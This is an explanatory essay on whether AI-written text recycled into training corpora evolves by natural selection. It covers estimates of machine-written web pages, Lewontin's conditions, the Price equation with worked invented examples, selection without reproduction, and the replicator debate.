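# Does model-generated text form a Darwinian population of replicators?

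## How a model's text gets into later models

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of existing writing, much of it from public websites. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted a great deal of model-written text on those websites, and developers have kept collecting it. Newer models are therefore trained partly on text that older models wrote, and they produce more text in turn.

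Some researchers describe this loop in the vocabulary of evolutionary biology, with texts as the things that vary, reproduce and compete. This may be a figure of speech, or model-written texts may literally evolve by natural selection, as finches and viruses do. To tell which is true, we need to know what happens to a piece of text between the model that writes it and the model that learns from it.

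### Following one paragraph

Suppose the owner of a repair shop asks a chatbot for a paragraph on descaling a kettle. The model handles text in *tokens*, chunks about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the request and what it has written so far. After "fill the kettle with white", the probabilities might be 0.8 for "vinegar", 0.05 for "wine" and tiny values for thousands of others (the numbers are invented). The program draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This random drawing is called *sampling*, and it is why the same request usually yields a different paragraph each time.

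The probabilities come from the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights are all that the model keeps from training. It has no separate copy of the training documents, so if it reproduces a sentence from one, it generates that sentence from the weights.

The shop owner corrects a line and publishes the page. Sooner or later the page is fetched by a *crawler*, a program that follows links and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has scanned the web since 2008, has the best-known public archive of crawled pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) drew on 71 of its scans, which averaged 2.74 billion saved pages each; about 58% of those pages held at least 500 characters of readable text. A developer's software then extracts the prose, removes duplicates and poor-quality pages, and adds books, computer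 code and other material. The result is a *corpus*, the collection of texts on which a model trains.

*Pretraining* is the long first stage of that training. At each position in the corpus, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that really comes next, and it shifts the weights very slightly in whatever direction makes the real token more probable. Formally, it minimises the cross-entropy

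L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens and p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to token xₜ after the tokens before it. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves what this implies for an idealised learner. If the learner is flexible enough to represent the true next-token probabilities of the published texts, minimising L recovers exactly those probabilities. If it isn't, it ends up with the closest set that it can represent. Real models only approximate this, but the direction of the pull is the same. The kettle paragraph is a hundred-odd tokens among trillions. It tugs the weights a minute distance towards its own wording, and the program moves on to the next document.

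After pretraining, developers train the model further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of material, such as model conversations or tasks with checkable answers, until it behaves like an assistant. This stage is called *post-training*. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that it draws mostly on newly generated data or on interaction with test environments. The make-up of the web therefore matters mainly to pretraining.

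Later, somebody asks the new model how to descale a kettle. It writes a paragraph that may list the steps in the same order and repeat the remark that rinsing is "pivotal". This completes one turn, or *generation*, of what the following sections call the *text cycle*.

The publishing half of the cycle is visible in the vocabulary of web pages. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted 27 words and phrases that models favour, including "pivotal" and "delve", on English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Their frequency rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to about 26 in 2026. This doesn't prove that the whole cycle is operating, because the models of 2023 already overused these words, and people publishing more model output would be enough to explain the rise. People picking up each other's vocabulary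 could also contribute.

Shorter routes skip the public web. Developers have models write *synthetic data*, which is text produced only for training, such as worked problems or textbook passages. They also train one model on another's answers, often a small model on a large one's. Some train on users' chatbot conversations, where their terms and the users' settings allow it. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) treats training on another model's output and training on a model's own output as the same kind of feedback loop, but the route matters for the biological question because the kettle page had to get past a shop owner, a crawler and a filter, while a developer who commissions a million worked problems has already decided to include them.

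### How much of the web models now write

Every estimate depends on a detector, a program that guesses from the wording whether a model wrote a text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) gives the standard definitions of a detector's two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written text that the detector labels as machine-written, and the false-negative rate is the share of machine-written text that it labels as human-written.

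The most careful estimate for the web as a whole comes from Visokay and colleagues. They scored 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to August 2026 with a detector called Open Pangram, and also scored the English ones with a second detector, Binoculars. They used the pages from before 2022 as a control. Hardly any model-written text existed on the web then, so nearly every page flagged from that period must be a false positive. They had set Open Pangram's cut-off to give 1% false positives on test texts, but on the pre-2022 pages it gave 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for pages mixing English with another language. After a statistical correction for false positives and false negatives, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 had model-written or model-edited text, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for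 pages with no English.

That interval looks too narrow for the evidence. False negative rates are harder to estimate than false positive rates because nobody has a set of ordinary web pages known to be machine-written, so the team had to use rates from benchmark collections. On the one non-English benchmark, Open Pangram detected only 36% of the machine-written text.

Estimates depend heavily on the choice of method. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center used the same archive and detector as Visokay and colleagues, but found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. The methodology published with their essay gives some of the reasons for the lower figure. Pew reports the raw share of pages over its cut-off, without correcting for machine text that the detector misses, and its cut-off is stricter, with false alarms on only about 1% of early pages.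 Correcting for misses at the rate Open Pangram shows on one English benchmark (28%) would raise Pew's figure to around 14%, which still leaves most of the gap. The different cut-offs and the 500-character minimum that Visokay and colleagues imposed probably explain some of the rest. Pew also found that its detector agreed with a commercial version on 96% of pages, but most pages are human-written, and two detectors that rarely raise an alarm will agree on most of those anyway.

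*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole websites rather than single pages, using the spread of Binoculars scores across fifteen pages per site. By this method, 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 consist mostly of machine-written prose, up from 2.0% in late 2022. Pooling pages improves accuracy a lot. On test sites, the method misclassified 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of machine-written ones. But He and Govindan made the machine-written test sites themselves, with eight known models or commercial site builders, and Binoculars often fails on text from the newest models. They therefore call their figure a lower bound. That caveat matters because Visokay and colleagues found Binoculars hardly better than chance on individual real web pages. The figure also covers only sites with at least fifteen substantial pages of English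 prose, about 117,000 of the 1.3 million sampled.

The share of machine-written text is higher among *new* pages than in a whole crawl, because a crawl also picks up pages that are many years old. Dolezal and colleagues sampled English pages by the date on which the Internet Archive first saved them, and classified about 35% of those from mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. In their own tests, the commercial detector they used, Pangram v3, made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words. But they tested only twenty machine-written and twenty human texts at each length, and a detector that is wrong one time in ten would classify all twenty texts correctly about one time in eight. Pew also reports 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they are not a random sample. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports a count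 by the firm Graphite of 65,000 web addresses, again with a single detector. In that count, machine-written articles became as numerous as human-written ones in November 2024, and the two have stayed roughly equal since.

Overall, models have written or edited between a tenth and a third of the English-language pages that crawlers now collect, and between a third and a half of the recent ones.

The share of machine text in a training corpus could be well below or well above these web figures, and developers of the leading models seldom publish enough to tell. A corpus can draw on many years of crawls. On the trend that Visokay and colleagues report, a corpus that took pages evenly from every scan between 2019 and August 2026 would be roughly 6 or 7% machine-written, even though the latest scan stands at 24%. The share also depends on which sites a developer prefers, since developers can count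 some sources several times and skip others. The same team found machine text on 27.5% of pages at the poorly linked edge of the web, where small businesses and personal sites sit, and on 11.6% of pages at its most heavily linked centre. Quality filters may remove less machine text than one would hope, as every page that He and Govindan classified had already passed a quality filter designed by the makers of Dolma, an open training corpus. Synthetic data adds further machine text that surveys of the web don't count.

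### Two claims in one question

The suggestion that model-written texts are Darwinian replicators runs two claims together.

One claim, the *population claim*, is that these texts vary, that later texts inherit traits from earlier ones, and that some texts leave more descendants than others because of those traits, so the mix of traits changes by natural selection. Darwin made a population claim about language in 1871 when, as Vanmassenhove recalls, he wrote that the survival of favoured words in the struggle for existence *is* natural selection. He did not need a theory of copying to make this claim.

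The *replicator claim* is only about copying, not about whether the copies compete or whether some do better than others. The biologist Richard Dawkins used "replicator" for anything that gets copied, and stricter writers use it only for things whose structure is passed on nearly intact.

A population can evolve by natural selection even if its members are not replicators. People do not copy themselves, and a child resembles each parent only in part, but height can still evolve by natural selection in a human population because partial resemblance is enough. (The parents' genes do replicate, but the argument about height depends only on the resemblance.) Replicators also do not always evolve by natural selection. A memo that an office photocopies is a replicator in Dawkins's broad sense, but if the copies differ only in smudges that nobody minds, the memos do not evolve by natural selection,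 no matter how many copies are made.

The population claim has firmer support in research on culture. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues write in *Machine Culture* that there is general agreement that culture shows variation, transmission and selection, though scholars still disagree about how far to push the comparison with genes. Their notion of transmission allows information to be lost, which a strict definition of a replicator does not. They also tentatively conjecture that selection of machine-generated content may become the main driver of cultural evolution once machines learn from that content. This is a bolder claim about populations, but it still doesn't require faithful copying.

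The same distinction between replicators and natural selection applies to the texts in the cycle. Suppose later models never reproduce the kettle paragraph, only its brisk step-by-step manner, and shop owners publish brisk drafts more often than rambling ones. Briskness could then spread by natural selection without a replicator in the strict sense. Or suppose models reproduce a standard software licence almost word for word, generation after generation, and slightly garbled versions get into later corpora as often as clean ones. The licence is then a replicator by nearly anyone's definition, but natural selection doesn't affect which versions spread.

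## Lewontin's three conditions

Biologists have a standard checklist for population claims of this kind. Its best-known version comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's theory to three principles in 1970 and wrote that a population will evolve for as long as they hold:

- individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation);
- individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness);
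- parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more (heritable fitness).

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) looked for counterexamples to this list and its rivals. The requirement that fitness be heritable has a simple one. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and offspring take after their parents in height. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height makes no difference to how many offspring its members have. Height has then evolved even though fitness wasn't inherited.

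The same thing could happen to texts. Suppose a developer's quality filter favours pages with numbered steps, and a model trained on those pages writes more numbered steps. The developer then switches to a filter that ignores numbering. Numbered pages in the second generation are no more likely to pass the new filter than other pages, but there are more of them than in the first generation.

By 1980 Lewontin required a heritable trait instead. In this version, members of a species vary in some trait, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or in remote generations. A model's kettle paragraph can therefore meet the second condition even if it resembles its parent only slightly, as long as it resembles a random page even less.

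The 1970 wording does get one case right that the later wording gets wrong. Suppose medium height is best, and individuals of medium height carry one "tall" gene and one "short" gene, so their offspring come in all three heights. The population can settle into a balance where height is heritable and some heights do better than others, yet every generation looks like the last. The later conditions all hold, so they wrongly predict change. The 1970 wording avoids this error because it requires fitness to be heritable, and here the most successful parents don't have especially successful offspring.

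In 1986, John Endler listed three conditions: variation in a trait, a consistent relationship between the trait and some component of success (survival, fertility or mating ability), and a consistent relationship between parents and offspring for that trait, at least partly independent of a shared environment. This independence matters a great deal for texts, since two paragraphs about kettles may resemble each other only because two shop owners made the same request. Mark Ridley's 1996 textbook has four conditions because he lists reproduction separately, and he defines fitness as an individual's average number of offspring relative to the population's average.

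None of these lists mentions genes or requires variation to be random, though some writers would add randomness as a condition. A ban on foresight is discussed later in connection with developers. Godfrey-Smith also sees no theoretical difference between natural and artificial selection, so a filter designed by a person can still be a source of selection. But the lists rely on biological notions more than they seem to. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* (2021), a workshop report on selection in non-living systems, argues that "heritable differences", "fitness-related traits" and "individuals" all need more formal definitions before anyone can apply the conditions in another field.

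### Recipes and what they leave out

Godfrey-Smith's main complaint is that people expect these lists both to define evolution by natural selection, so that we can recognise a case of it, and to supply a recipe, a set of ingredients that reliably produces change. A list short enough to work as a recipe will miss real cases, and we can't predict much from a definition that covers them all.

He illustrates this with a population of two types, A and B, whose members all reproduce by splitting in two. The A's have a more efficient metabolism and split every day, while the B's split every second day. If the population starts with one of each, it will have sixteen A's and four B's after four days. This is plainly natural selection, but every individual has exactly two offspring, so comparing numbers of offspring, as Lewontin and Ridley do, shows no difference in fitness.

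We could compare growth rates instead. The A's multiply by 2 each day and the B's by √2, or about 1.41, which gives the right answer here. But growth rates of this kind require further assumptions, such as asexual reproduction, fixed schedules of birth and death, and a stable mix of ages. Godfrey-Smith concludes that the short recipes describe an *idealised* population, in which everybody reproduces in step. Basil and many insects live like that, but people don't, so in their case the recipe is literally true only of a simpler, imaginary version of the real population. Endler avoids the idealisation, but he lists several ways of doing well without saying how they add up, so an advantage in mating could cancel a disadvantage in survival and his conditions wouldn't show it.

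The text cycle doesn't take a fixed amount of time either. A developer can train on a synthetic paragraph within weeks of generating it, while a crawler may not reach a page on a repair shop's website for years. Two styles could therefore have the same number of descendants per text but spread at very different speeds.

Another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, which he takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon, concerns inheritance. Twelve individuals are divided equally among three levels of wealth. The wealthy have more children, and wealthier parents have wealthier children, so all of Lewontin's conditions hold. But children also tend to be poorer than their parents, and in Godfrey-Smith's example this exactly cancels the advantage of the rich. The next generation again has four individuals at each level. To explain how this can happen when wealth is strongly heritable, we need to be more exact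 about what heritability measures.

### Heritability and the Price equation

Suppose we draw a graph with a dot for each parent, placing the parent's trait on the horizontal axis and the average trait of its offspring on the vertical axis. The line that best fits the dots lets us predict offspring from parents, and *heritability*, in the sense that Godfrey-Smith uses, is the slope of that line:

h = Cov(z′, z) / Var(z),

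where z is the parent's trait, z′ is the average trait of its offspring, Cov is the covariance (how far the two rise and fall together) and Var is the variance (how widely the parents differ). With a slope of 1, a difference between two parents reappears in full between their offspring. With a slope of 0, the parents' difference tells us nothing about the offspring.

Geneticists often define heritability instead as the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes. The slope has the advantage here of not assuming genes or any other mechanism. It can also be negative, if parents with more of a trait have offspring with less of it, and Godfrey-Smith suspects this may be common in culture. A population with a negative slope would still respond to selection, though hardly in a way that could build an adaptation.

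A line has a height as well as a slope, and heritability leaves the height out. In Brandon's example the slope is 0.74, but the whole line sits low, so that offspring are on average poorer than their parents. The *Price equation*, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, keeps track of both:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz).

The left side is the change in the population's average trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is the *selection term*, where w is relative fitness, an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average number. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there's no overall tendency.

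The other term, called the *transmission term*, deals with inheritance. For each parent, Δz is the average trait of its offspring minus its own. E_w averages these differences over all parents, weighting each parent by its number of offspring, so a parent with none doesn't count. The term is zero if offspring match their parents on average.

*Evolution and Natural Selection*, a later textbook chapter by Godfrey-Smith, points out that the equation can describe real populations without simplifying them. It is true of any population for which we can say who descends from whom. Some critics hold that this makes it too easy to satisfy, an objection that is part of the question of whether talk of selection is literal. Because the equation is so general, we can't always feed its output back in to predict the generation after.

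In an invented example, a stock phrase occurs in 10% of the texts in a corpus. Texts that contain it count twice as much in the next training run, perhaps because the developer includes them twice. The phrase appears in 30% of the new texts that descend from texts with it, and in 5% of those that descend from other texts. The example treats every new text as having one identifiable parent, which is a large assumption for a language model.

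| | Texts with the phrase | Texts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the corpus | 10% | 90% |
| Weight in the next training run | 2 | 1 |
| Relative fitness, w | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| Offspring containing the phrase | 30% | 5% |
| Average change from parent to offspring, Δz | −0.70 | +0.05 |

The trait z is 1 for a text with the phrase and 0 for a text without it, so the average of z is the phrase's share of the corpus. The average weight is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, and dividing each weight by 1.1 gives the relative fitnesses. Heritability is the difference in average z between the two groups' offspring, 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

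All three of Lewontin's conditions hold, so we would expect the phrase to spread. Some texts contain it and some don't, texts with the phrase leave twice as many offspring, and their offspring are six times as likely to contain it.

The selection term is positive because texts with the phrase make up 10% of the corpus but are the parents of 18.2% of the next generation. The term is a covariance, the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which here is 0.1 × 1.818 − 1 × 0.1 = +0.082.

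The transmission term is slightly larger in magnitude and has the opposite sign. Texts with the phrase have 18.2% of the offspring and lose 0.70 on average, while the rest have 81.8% and gain 0.05. The term is therefore 0.182 × (−0.70) + 0.818 × 0.05 = −0.086.

The terms add up to a fall of just under half a percentage point, from 10% to about 9.5%, so the phrase has become rarer even though it is heritable and has an advantage.

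The *breeder's equation*, the usual shortcut in plant and animal breeding, gives the wrong prediction here. It multiplies the strength of selection by heritability, which gives 0.082 × 0.25, or a rise of about 2 percentage points to 12%. The equation assumes that inheritance alone would leave the average unchanged, but in this example it would lower the phrase's frequency to 7.5%.

So selection made a difference, since without it the phrase would have ended at 7.5% instead of 9.5%. Selection's share of the change depends on how we split the total. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers a version of the equation that compares fitness with the *offspring's* trait, which here gives +0.020 for selection and −0.025 for inheritance. Godfrey-Smith replies that the two factors interact, and that any two-part split has to put the interaction somewhere. He regards neither version as the correct one.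 Both add up to the same fall, and here selection's contribution is positive in both.

If the rates stayed the same every turn, the phrase would settle at about 9.2% of texts, compared with 6.7% without the double weighting. Selection would still act in every generation at that steady state, keeping the phrase more common than inheritance alone would make it.

If the phrase had started at 2%, its share would have risen to about 6% in one turn. Without selection it would still have risen to 5.5%, because models put the phrase into 5% of texts whose parents lacked it. Whether a phrase's share rises or falls is therefore weak evidence of whether selection favors it. Even if the whole text cycle produced the growth of "pivotal" and "delve" that Pew measured on web pages, models' tendency to add these words to texts whose parents lacked them could account for nearly all of it.

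Whether the phrase evolved by natural selection depends on which of two uses of "natural selection", distinguished in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, we adopt. In the "focused" use, natural selection is one factor among several, the one that the selection term is meant to capture, and it clearly acts on the phrase. In the "capacious" use, natural selection is Darwin's whole cycle of variation, inheritance and reproduction, and most authors who use the term this way expect the population to change as a result. Okasha counts a population as undergoing natural selection even when biased inheritance exactly offsets the effect of selection. Darwin seems to have taken the same view, since he used his theory to explain why some plant species keep two forms of flower indefinitely.

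Godfrey-Smith's own solution is to give both a recipe and a definition. His recipe, for populations with discrete generations, adds the condition that offspring inherit the trait without directional bias, which the phrase does not meet. He defines evolution by natural selection more loosely, as change due to variation among the members of a population, where the variation causes different rates of reproduction and offspring inherit it. This definition allows other causes to push in the opposite direction.

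The word "causes" there adds a requirement that the Price equation can't express. The equation gives the same result whatever the reason texts with the phrase count double. If the developer's filter rewards the phrase itself, the phrase is under selection. If the phrase is just common on heavily linked sites that the developer includes twice, it is carried along, and whatever got those sites included twice is under selection instead. If the double counting came from a scripting error, the phrase's success is an accident.

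Okasha tries to separate out accident mathematically by splitting each individual's number of offspring into the number expected from its traits and environment and a chance deviation from that number. Godfrey-Smith objects that an individual can have exactly the expected number by accident. For example, a cat expected to have two surviving kittens might have two because a flood missed their basket. He thinks simply requiring a causal link works better, though it is crude.

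A population can also meet the conditions and not change when the parents with the most offspring aren't the ones that pass on the trait. Suppose that two kinds of page use the phrase, popular listicles and obscure manuals. The listicles have many offspring, which drop the phrase, while the manuals have few, which keep it. On average, texts with the phrase could still have more offspring than texts without it, and their offspring could still be more likely to have it. Okasha concludes that what matters is whether an individual's fitness correlates with the traits of its *offspring*. Godfrey-Smith answers with a population in which every parent has a trait to the same degree, but a few prolific parents happen to have offspring with more of it. This population meets Okasha's requirement, but selection can't have acted on the trait because the parents didn't differ in it.

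### Filtering without reproduction

Much of what happens to texts between one model and the next is removal. If pages with numbered steps make up 30% of a crawl, and a quality filter discards half of the other pages but none of the numbered ones, numbered pages will make up 46% of what remains, even though no one has written any new text.

Biologists call this *culling*. Godfrey-Smith's example also has no reproduction. In a population of A's and B's, the B's die faster because they are worse at fighting off disease. Ridley's list and Lewontin's later one exclude culling because both require offspring. Endler and Lewontin in 1970 count differences in survival as differences in fitness, but if survival is enough, heritability isn't necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their lists. The Price equation can handle culling because, as the textbook chapter notes, its link between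 "ancestors" and "descendants" can be mere persistence. Each surviving page is then its own descendant, the transmission term is zero, and the selection term accounts for the whole rise of 16 percentage points.

Culling is usually considered part of natural selection but not the whole of it. Godfrey-Smith largely agrees, but he doesn't think there's a sharp line. When generations overlap, there is no particular moment at which the survivors reproduce and the process becomes evolution, because some individuals have already reproduced, some are about to and some never will. In his view, the clear cases include reproduction and run for many generations. The further a fragment of the process is from those cases, the less it deserves the name, and he considers it empty to ask for the smallest fragment that qualifies.

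Papale's *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (2021) goes further and drops reproduction from the requirements. Papale divides natural selection into two grades. The minimal grade needs variation that affects fitness, plus *memory*, meaning that the mix of variants at one time correlates with the mix at an earlier time, so the effects of selection aren't immediately lost. Culling qualifies because the survivors persist. The paradigmatic grade, which can produce adaptations, also needs *regeneration*, a process that keeps up the population's numbers. Reproduction supplies both, but Papale argues that other processes can too.

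He borrows much of this from Charbonneau. *Populations without Reproduction* (2014) imagines a laboratory that synthesises bacteria which can't reproduce. The experimenter exposes them to a poison, counts the survivors of each type, enters the proportions in a spreadsheet, and synthesises a new batch in those proportions. After enough rounds, the most resistant type takes over. No bacterium in the new batch has a parent in the old one, because the spreadsheet merges the survivors' contributions into a few totals.

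Training a language model similarly merges the contributions of many texts into a set of numbers, which the model then uses to produce new texts. If Charbonneau's bacteria evolve by natural selection, texts might too, even if nobody could ever tell which text descends from which.

Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, reply in defense of the standard view. They point out that its defenders generally accept a weak form of natural selection by survival alone, so the dispute is about Papale's paradigmatic grade. They deny that the synthetic bacteria reach this grade, because each batch is new, with no biological link to the last, and the process depends almost entirely on the experimenter. They compare crediting the bacteria with a capacity to evolve to calling someone a good swimmer when other people are moving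 her limbs.

The swimmer comparison seems to me the weaker of these objections, because viruses also rely on cells to do most of the work of copying them, yet they evolve. The lack of a link between individuals is more serious. But Zhang and Li confine their argument to biology and leave open whether cultural evolution needs parents and offspring.

Papale's other main example is the *holobiont*, an animal or plant together with its microbes. In a model by the biologist Joan Roughgarden, holobionts release their microbes into a common pool, and young hosts pick up microbes from it at random. Holobionts with helpful microbes put more of them into the pool, so the next generation has more helpful microbes, although no new holobiont gets its set from any one predecessor. Zhang and Li accept that the population renews itself without lineages here, but dispute that selection acts on holobionts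 as wholes. A mutation that kills the host needn't kill its microbes, which can move to another host, and a complex adaptation would need particular hosts and microbes to stay together over many generations. A similar difficulty arises for a paragraph in a corpus, since its vocabulary, order of steps and facts can each influence later texts without the others.

A simulation in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026) is meant to prove that natural selection can work without reproduction. An environment produces units of two types, A and B, and extinctions wipe out all of them at regular intervals. Each A changes the environment in a lasting way that makes later A's more likely. In one version, B's have no such effect but start with twice the production rate. With unlimited resources, A's still make up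 83% of the population after only two extinctions.

The simulation does show a type spreading because of what its members do, without any traceable parents. But it has no mutation, so it can only show a change in the mix of existing types, as Papale and colleagues acknowledge. That falls within the weak form of selection that Zhang and Li say their side already accepts. Someone who wants to keep reproduction as a condition could also object that the A's do produce more A's, collectively and through the environment, and that all that is missing is a record of which ones produced which.

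The disagreement between Papale and the standard view matters little for a single act of filtering. If a developer discards half the pages in a crawl, whether we call the change natural selection or only part of it depends mostly on where we draw the boundary. The disagreement matters once a model trains on the filtered pages and writes new ones. If the new pages contain more numbered steps because the filter favoured numbered steps, Papale's conditions are met whether or not any new page has a parent, while on the standard view we would still have to identify the parents.

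## Replicators and degrees of Darwinian population

If natural selection needs parents and offspring, the strictest way to identify them is to look for copies. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins based his account of evolution on copying. Bodies die, and sexual reproduction breaks up their combinations of genes, but a gene can last for millions of years as a chain of near-identical copies. He called such a thing a *replicator*, and named three qualities that make one replicator more common than its rivals: *longevity* (how long a copy lasts), *fecundity* (how quickly it produces more copies) and *copying fidelity* (how accurate those copies are).

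Dawkins at first had very accurate copying in mind. Gil-White (2008), in *Let the meme be (a meme)*, quotes him describing replicators as "astonishingly faithful" copiers that make only occasional mistakes. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins widened the term to anything that leaves copies, by whatever means, and distinguished *active* replicators, which affect their own chances of leaving copies, from *passive* ones, which don't. A gene for sharper eyesight is active, since animals that see better have more offspring and so pass on more copies. A photocopied office memo is passive, but it would become active if staff chose the cleanest sheet to copy, and selection could then favor sheets with fewer smudges.

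Dawkins thought that culture had its own replicators, such as tunes, fashions and ideas, which pass from mind to mind by imitation. He called them *memes*. *Universal Darwinism and Human History* quotes his prediction that any new kind of replicator will tend to take over and start a new kind of evolution. People seem to constantly alter ideas as they pass them on and to blend them with others, which Dawkins saw as a difficulty, though he suggested that this might be an illusion.

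Later writers on memes, including Susan Blackmore, kept the word "replicator" but relaxed the requirement that copying be accurate. Gil-White complains that they reversed Dawkins's argument. Dawkins first asked whether memes replicate accurately enough to evolve by natural selection. His followers first decided that memes do evolve this way, then called them replicators regardless of how accurately they replicate. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether memes are replicators, because they define the word differently.

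Genes rarely interact with the outside world directly, so the philosopher David Hull (1980) distinguished two roles in evolution. The replicator passes on its structure. The *interactor*, roughly what Dawkins called a *vehicle*, deals with its surroundings as a unit, and its success or failure determines which replicators leave more copies. When fast deer escape from wolves and slow ones don't, the deer are the interactors and their genes are the replicators. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, the philosopher Robert Brandon used this distinction to separate biologists' long-running argument about the "unit" of selection into two questions, one about replicators and one about interactors.

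### Selection without copies

Lewontin's conditions involve only one role, since the same individuals vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Godfrey-Smith thinks this simpler picture is the right one to build on. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* gives his reason, which is that the replicator concept sets an absolute standard, the faithful transfer of structure between generations, while selection needs only a comparative one. Parent and offspring must be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations.

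In an invented example, two asexual creatures are 190 cm and 160 cm tall. The taller one's offspring average 181 cm and the shorter one's average 169 cm. No two individuals need to be the same height. If both parents leave the same number of offspring, the average height stays at 175 cm, but if the taller one leaves twice as many, it rises to 177 cm. Offspring that differ from their parent by 9 cm still resemble it closely enough for selection to change the average, because the two parents differ by 30 cm. If everyone in the population were within a centimetre of the same height, the same inaccuracy would hide any family resemblance.

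Sexual reproduction is a further problem for replicators. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) pressed Godfrey-Smith on this in "Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection", an exchange about his book of the same name. The biologist David Queller, one of the three reviewers, agreed that selection doesn't require faithful replicators, but he couldn't see why Dawkins refused to count whole organisms as imperfect but good-enough replicators. Godfrey-Smith answered that Dawkins's replicators are supposed to persist. A bacterium's offspring can be seen as a continuation of its parent, but a child of two unlike parents can't be a continuation of both. He uses "reproduction" to mean making a new individual, which two parents can do together.

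Defenders of the replicator view can fall back on genes, whose faithful copying explains why sexual organisms resemble their parents. Godfrey-Smith considers this a fact about life on Earth, not a requirement of selection. He imagines organisms that break down their genes once they have grown up and rebuild them from their proteins just before reproducing. Offspring would still resemble their parents, even without an unbroken chain of DNA copies between them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suspects that such thought experiments contain a hidden replicator, and he asks for a mechanism that clearly lacks one. The philosopher Kim Sterelny grants that we can imagine such organisms but doubts that this matters, since Godfrey-Smith himself thinks the chemistry is probably impossible.

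Sterelny prefers to defend replicators by pointing to what selection can build with them. He calls his position the *Williams-Dawkins Conjecture*, after Dawkins and the biologist George Williams. It holds that populations need high-fidelity inheritance to evolve richly, and that every feasible kind of high-fidelity inheritance depends directly or indirectly on replication.

A small calculation shows why fidelity matters. Selection assembles an eye or a complicated tool from many small improvements, and each has to last long enough for the next to join it. Suppose a structure has n parts, and an offspring reproduces each part correctly with probability q, independently of the others. The whole structure then comes through intact with probability qⁿ. If its bearers leave w times as many offspring as their rivals, and nobody reinvents the structure from scratch, it can last only if

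w × qⁿ > 1.

If a structure has ten parts and each is inherited with 90% accuracy, only about 35% of offspring inherit the whole structure, so its bearers need almost three times as many offspring as their rivals to maintain it. At 99% accuracy, they need only about 11% more offspring than their rivals. But with a hundred parts, they need about 2.7 times as many even at 99% accuracy. Biologists use the term *error catastrophe* for cases where inaccurate inheritance destroys adaptations faster than selection can accumulate them.

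The calculation requires no fixed level of accuracy, because strong selection can make up for inaccurate inheritance. Gil-White makes the same point with Williams's 1966 definition of a gene as hereditary information under a selection bias at least several times its rate of change. For traits that vary by degrees, the size and direction of copying errors matter more than how often they occur. The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that nobody retells a story exactly, so a story's rate of change is 100% and no selection could keep up. But if every inexact copy counts as a change, human height would fail Williams's definition too, since hardly any child grows to exactly a parent's height.

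In the other half of the conjecture, Sterelny accepts that accurate cultural inheritance in humans probably doesn't work by replication. He says "indirectly" because this inheritance depends on psychological abilities that evolved through genes. So a population can have accurate inheritance without any replicators of its own, provided that something else has already evolved the mechanisms for it. The conjecture is then a plausible claim about where fidelity ultimately comes from, and it doesn't undermine Godfrey-Smith's main point. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* similarly treats the options as nested, with replicator models as one kind of selection model and selection models as one kind of evolutionary model.

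### Paradigm cases and marginal ones

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, replaced a single boundary between what does and doesn't evolve by natural selection with a range of cases. A *Darwinian population* is a collection of things that can evolve by natural selection, and a *Darwinian individual* is any member of one. A population fits his *minimal* concept if it meets Lewontin's conditions and the variation helps to cause the differences in reproduction. Many populations fit this concept even though they will never evolve anything complicated. Sterelny's example is the cells of a single worker ant, which divide, produce daughter cells that resemble their parents, and acquire mutations that make some reproduce more than others.

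*Paradigm* populations have further features that let selection produce new and complex adaptations. In *marginal* populations, even the basic features are partial or doubtful. For instance, it may be unclear whether a wolf pack reproduces or merely grows and splits. This approach does not require an answer, and a population of packs could start out marginal, become a clear but minimal case, and later become a paradigm one.

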